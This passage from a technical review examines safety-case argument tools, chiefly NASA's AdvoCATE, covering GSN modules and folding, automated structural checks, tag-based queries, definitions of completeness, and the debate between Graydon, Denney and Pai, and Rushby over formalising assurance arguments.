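  - EqpRel, inside DetReq, on the reliability of the equipment
- GBDAAHazMit, on hazards that the system itself might introduce
- ThrtVolDef, on the volume of airspace to be watched
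- FlightPhases, with six arguments for phases such as take-off and entry into the corridor

A module can refer to its siblings and to the modules immediately inside it. For example, the avoidance module cites a goal in its sibling DetReq as context. It can't cite EqpRel, which is inside DetReq, but DetReq can because EqpRel is its child.

Suppose the team writing the avoidance argument needs a claim that the radar is reliable. The detection team has to publish such a claim in DetReq and support it from EqpRel. This adds a step, but the detection team can then replace a radar, or reorganise the whole reliability argument, without finding out who else relied on its details. As long as the public claim still holds, the avoidance argument can stay as it is. Denney and Pai list two possible relaxations, letting a module refer to the children of its siblings or to its own grandchildren, but either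 would reduce the benefit of keeping a module's contents private.

AdvoCATE can draw an overview of the modules and the dependencies between them. In this example, the top-level module depends on the modules for avoidance, detection and hazards, and the avoidance module depends on FlightPhases. When someone edits a module, the software can redraw the overview or flag it as out of date. It could not update the modules to match changes made in the overview.

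### Using folding and modules together

A hinode encloses nodes that are already in the diagram, and the only loss from deleting it is convenience. A module boundary restricts what authors may link to, so removing it changes who has to be consulted about a change. Denney and colleagues also point out that a hinode has one starting node, while a module can hold several separate arguments, and that a hinode can begin at a strategy, which has no equivalent among GSN modules.

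Teams on a large project would probably want both, with a module for each team and folding within each module. But Denney and Pai had not combined them, and they list a combined treatment of hierarchy, modules and patterns as future work. Their theory of hierarchy covers only basic GSN, and their theory of modules has no hinodes. They left the modular elements out of the version of the detect-and-avoid argument that they folded.

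Combining the theories would take more than listing all the node types in one definition. An away goal has its evidence in another module, so a combined theory would need a rule for whether the contents of a box containing one are fully developed. That determines whether the box is a hierarchical strategy or hierarchical evidence. If the answer depends on the other module, editing that module could change the box's type. The theory would also need a rule for whether other modules can still cite a public node after it has been folded into a box.

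Denney and Whiteside also suggested enclosing a whole pattern in a hinode to record where the pattern had been used.

Later researchers have taken modules in different directions from the combined theory that Denney and Pai had in mind. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* builds on a proposal by Mirzaei, Thomas and Conrad (2020) to combine modular safety cases with dynamic ones, which re-evaluate design-time assumptions while the system is running. In *Making Modular Assurance Cases Work Using Structured Assurance Case Metamodel(SACM)*, Fenn, Wei and colleagues (2020) used a standard data model for assurance cases.

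## What can a machine check in such an argument, and what is left to people?

AdvoCATE checks the structure of an argument every time someone saves it. Each check has one of three settings. An error means that the author should correct the structure as soon as possible, a warning means that it is acceptable for the time being, and the third setting turns the check off. Users can change the settings, but Denney and Pai describe these defaults:

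| Check | What triggers it | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles | a chain of links leads back to its start | error in arguments, off for patterns |
| Identifiers | two nodes in a fragment have the same identifier | error |
| Roots | more than one node has no incoming link | error |
| Pattern gaps | a node marked as having a gap lacks a parameter or its type | error |
| Parents | a node has more than one incoming link | warning in arguments, off for patterns |
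| Strategies | a goal links directly to another goal | warning |

The tool gives a warning when it allows something that the tree definition forbids. For example, an engineer who links one test report to two claims sees a warning but can continue. Cycles should be rare, because they can only enter an argument when someone pastes in a pattern that contains a loop. None of these checks would detect that someone had deleted the battery argument's claim about thermal runaway.

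### Searching an argument by tags and links

In addition to writing a node's text, engineers can tag the node with information such as a hazard's severity and likelihood, or the regulation a claim addresses. Queries in AdvoCATE's query language can use both these tags and the links between nodes.

Denney and Pai demonstrate it on part of the safety case for the Swift, the unmanned aircraft from the earlier examples. This part concerns the hazard that the nose pitches down unexpectedly during descent and landing, which could destroy the aircraft and damage the runway. An assessor who wants to know where the argument deals with regulations can run this query:

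`isGoal & hasAttribute(regulation) | isBelow(isGoal & hasAttribute(regulation))`

The part before the vertical bar selects every goal with a regulation tag, and the part after it adds everything beneath those goals. The query returns two short branches, which together contain ten of the argument's more than one hundred nodes. In one, the claim that the aircraft does not exceed the required rate of descent rests on a claim that thrust does not drop rapidly. In the other, the claim that its speed stays close to the target approach speed rests on a claim about the propulsion system. Neither branch contains evidence, so the assessor can see at once that the argument contains references to the regulations but does not yet establish that the aircraft meets them. Adding the number of the US regulation on approach speeds to the query leaves only the second branch.

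If nobody has tagged a relevant goal, the query will miss it, and the assessor may wrongly conclude that the argument ignores the regulation. Graydon objected that Denney and his co-authors had not shown that such queries improve on a plain text search enough to justify the work of tagging. In this example, a search of the node text for "regulation" would have found nothing, because none of the ten nodes contains the word. But someone first had to decide which goals the regulations applied to, which was probably the harder part of the job.

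Users can also calculate measures of progress in the same language. Denney and Pai define one called "developedClaimRatio" as the number of goals marked undeveloped divided by the total number of goals. For the battery argument it is one third, because one of the three goals, G3, is undeveloped. The name suggests that a higher number is better, but the number falls as the work advances, so a manager could misinterpret it even if AdvoCATE calculated it correctly.

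### When is an argument complete?

Users can also state a property an argument should have, using "for all" and "there exists". AdvoCATE then reports whether the argument passes and, if it fails, lists the nodes responsible. Denney and Pai test whether the same part of the Swift argument is complete. It fails, as it should, because the claim about thrust has no nodes beneath it.

They are less consistent about what "complete" means. In the 2015 hierarchy paper, Denney and colleagues treat the condition that every goal reaches some evidence as equivalent to the condition that every path ends in evidence, but the battery argument's empty redundancy strategy, S2, showed that the two can differ.

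The property that Denney and Pai give AdvoCATE is different again. As they explain it, every goal must have some node below it from which every path ends in evidence. If "below" means directly below, as their notation suggests, and the paths follow only support links, the three tests give these results:

| Argument | Every goal reaches some evidence | AdvoCATE's property | Every path ends in evidence |
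|---|---|---|---|
| Battery argument as published | fails | fails | fails |
| G3 supported by a test report, S2 still empty | passes | passes | fails |
| The same argument placed under a larger claim, by a single strategy | passes | fails | fails |
| G3 supported and S2 finished, with no larger claim | passes | passes | passes |

In the second row, G1 satisfies AdvoCATE's property because the strategy S1 is finished, so the state of S2 makes no difference. In the third row, the new top claim has only one strategy beneath it, and one path from that strategy ends at S2. The property therefore misses the gap when it is directly under the top goal but detects it when the argument is part of a larger one, which makes the property a poor test of completeness. If "below" includes nodes further down, the property is equivalent to the weakest test and misses the gap in both places.

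Elsewhere in the same manuscript, Denney and Pai call an argument complete when every path from every claim leads to evidence. Checking against this strict definition finds the gap wherever it occurs.

Checking the links cannot determine whether the gap matters. If S2 is there only for extra assurance, a project team could reasonably proceed without finishing it, or delete it.

Denney and Pai also suggest checking that certain claims have at least two independent routes to evidence. A program can count the routes but can't determine whether they are independent. Two evidence nodes may point to the same report, or two batteries may share a compartment that overheats.

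Tags allow some checks to go beyond structure. For example, a project could require a particular kind of evidence for every claim about a high-risk hazard. Denney and Pai call this a lightweight form of semantic checking. Such a check would catch a high-risk claim with the wrong kind of evidence, but not a catastrophic hazard tagged as minor. They treat the search for fallacies, counter-evidence and gaps in knowledge as a separate task, and acknowledge that existing methods of evaluating an argument depend largely on people.

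### Can a reviewer examine less of the argument?

In their 2013 paper on patterns, Denney and Pai suggested that if a program guarantees that an argument follows its pattern, certification authorities could look for fallacies in the small pattern instead of the large argument built from it. Denney and colleagues were more cautious about folding in 2015, writing that a folded safety case "must still be reviewed in its entirety".

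The same caution applies to patterns. A reviewer of the Swift hazard pattern could judge whether it is sensible to argue from a mitigation mechanism to a safety requirement. But that review could not establish whether sizing the wires correctly is enough to prevent an electrical overload, or catch the wrong requirement number in the P-table, because the wires, the overload and the requirement appear only when someone fills in that table.

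A pattern can save a reviewer from judging the same form of reasoning hundreds of times. If an argument covers five hundred requirements, the reviewer could study the pattern once, then check in each row of the table whether the mitigation suits its hazard. That would probably be quicker than reading two thousand nodes, but the reviewer would still have to consider every case.

### Has the tool saved anyone work?

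The 500-element Swift argument and the 2,000-node argument for the transport aircraft show that engineers can build arguments of this size with the tool. Denney and Pai do not report how long either would have taken by hand, how many mistakes the tool prevented, or whether reviewers understood the result better.

Denney and Pai hypothesize that the tool saves time and reduces errors, based partly on their experience of writing safety cases for real aircraft operations, which regulators then examined. That experience suggests the tool is usable in practice, but without a comparison it can't show that the tool made the cases faster to write or better. They planned to evaluate the tool in other areas of aviation.

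Graydon had raised this problem in 2015, when he called the claim of automatic instantiation "perhaps misleading" because people still have to supply the content, in a table or some other form. He also knew of no evidence that engineers often make structural mistakes when they fill in patterns by hand, or that an ordinary review would miss them. He proposed an experiment to compare the defects and working time of two groups of volunteers. One group would fill in informal patterns and review the results, and the other would use a tool that checked the parameters.

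The wrong requirement number in the Swift example is one example of a human error that a strict check could catch. But the error was already in the table when the program ran, so a fair experiment would have to count the mistakes people make in preparing the tables as well as those in the finished arguments.

### The dispute over formal assurance arguments

Graydon made this criticism as part of a wider survey of proposals to formalise safety and security arguments. He searched four digital libraries and selected twenty papers. None gave substantial evidence that formalisation helped or that it addressed a real problem for engineers. By his count, six of them, including the 2013 patterns paper, claimed or implied that mechanical checking would justify more confidence in an argument's conclusion.

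Graydon doubted this because of the kinds of mistake that safety arguments contain. A formal fallacy, such as using the conclusion as a premise, is visible in the argument's form, while an informal fallacy depends on what the words mean. He gives the example of a fictional Desert Bank. Given that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, a program concludes that the Desert Bank is next to a river. Each step follows the rules, but "bank" has a different meaning in each premise.

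Greenwell and colleagues had earlier examined three safety arguments and recorded 45 fallacies. The most common were supporting a claim with the wrong reasons (16 cases) and using ambiguous language (10). In five more cases, the argument left out key evidence. Graydon concluded that none of the seven kinds of fallacy was strictly formal, so a proof checker might have caught few or none of them. Putting an argument into logic could also make it harder for managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors to read.

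Denney and Pai write in the *Tool Support* manuscript that their definitions place almost no constraints on what a node contains, so the text can remain informal. They contrast this with work in which the claims themselves are written in a formal logic. In a footnote, they add that this distinction has sometimes been misunderstood in the literature, and cite Graydon's paper.

The charge against Graydon is mostly unfair, because he distinguishes between giving a notation an exact syntax, replacing words with symbols, and making an argument deductive. He classes the papers on patterns and hierarchy under formally specified syntax, and notes that their nodes may still contain natural language. Denney and Pai have a better case against his overall verdict, which covers all twenty papers together, since much of his argument about fallacies and unreadable logic has little bearing on diagrams that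 contain ordinary prose. But his question whether structural errors are common enough to matter does apply to their work, and they do not answer it.

### Putting the claims into logic

Rushby is the best-known advocate of going further. In papers from 2010 and 2013, which Graydon discusses, Rushby proposed translating the suitable parts of a safety argument into logic and using a proof checker to test whether the conclusion follows. Experts would still make their judgements outside the proof. If reviewers approved a document, for instance, they would record their approval as an axiom that the proof could use.

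Reviewers could then experiment with the argument. If they removed the assumption that the spare battery fails independently, the proof of the redundancy branch should fail, and they would see whether the top claim still followed. Rushby hoped this would leave experts more time for questions that need their judgement. He accepted that the benefit depends on how often real safety cases contain faulty logic, and called for experiments to find out.

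Rushby's 2015 report gives the example of the claim x/y > 3, which is meaningless unless y is nonzero. One claim may therefore depend on another just to have a meaning. If a claim could depend on any other claim in the same step, two claims could depend on each other. Rushby prevents this by letting a claim depend only on the claims that come before it in that step. Denney and Pai's definition would need an addition to express this rule, because the nodes below a strategy have no order.

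Denney and Pai describe how other researchers connected the D-Case Editor, another tool for drawing safety arguments, to Agda. Agda is a programming language and also a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a formal proof as a person constructs it. In Agda, a proposition is a type and a proof of it is a program of that type. An engineer writes the argument as a formal proof and imports it into the editor. Checking the argument for consistency then means checking the types.

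A proof of this kind is only as useful as the translation of the claim into logic. Graydon quotes an example in which Brunel and Cazin translated into logic the claim that an aircraft's detect-and-avoid function is correct. Roughly, their formula requires that whenever an obstacle is closer than the minimum distance, the distance never reaches zero before it exceeds the minimum again. An aircraft that missed another by one metre and then moved away would satisfy it. A proof checker could confirm that the design meets the formula, but an aviation expert would have to decide whether the formula is an acceptable definition of "correct".

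AdvoCATE makes this decision visible when it brings formal proofs into an argument. In the Swift example, an engineer selects the informal claim that the controller for the ailerons, the surfaces that roll the aircraft, is implemented correctly, then supplies a formal version, which requires a particular program variable to represent the desired aileron position. AdvoCATE adds the formal version below the original claim, along with separate claims that it is a valid translation of the requirement and that the chosen variable is the right one. The verification tool AutoCert can then check the formal claim, and AdvoCATE attaches the resulting proof steps beneath it. People still have to support the claims about the translation.

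### Shared formats and live evidence

According to Denney and colleagues, the 2011 version of the GSN standard had few syntax rules and no formal semantics, so tool developers filled the gaps separately. In *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, Wei, Kelly and colleagues (2019) found that AdvoCATE and four other tools each defined their own data model for GSN, so one tool might not be able to read another's arguments.

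They promoted a common model, the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), and provided a translation from GSN into it. The Object Management Group, an industry standards body, had issued SACM. A program can check an argument stored in such a model against rules like the ban on linking a strategy directly to evidence. This ban is also one of Denney and Pai's conditions.

Wei and colleagues cite earlier work on AdvoCATE among the motivations for two of SACM's features: writing claims in formal as well as natural languages, and tracing evidence to the actual item it describes. They acknowledge its influence on what a tool should be able to do, but they do not adopt Denney and Pai's definitions. Odu and colleagues drew on those definitions more directly when they adapted the 2013 account of patterns for use with language models.

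SACM also supports arguments that a program re-evaluates while the system is running. Wei and colleagues describe a project in which sensor data updates the models that serve as evidence, and any change triggers a new evaluation of the safety case. The D-Case Editor has a simpler version, in which the status of an evidence node depends on whether a measured value stays within a set range. Such a node could track the battery's temperature, and G3 would lose that support as soon as the temperature rose too high. Engineers would still have to choose the limit and justify the claim that a battery below it is safe from thermal runaway.
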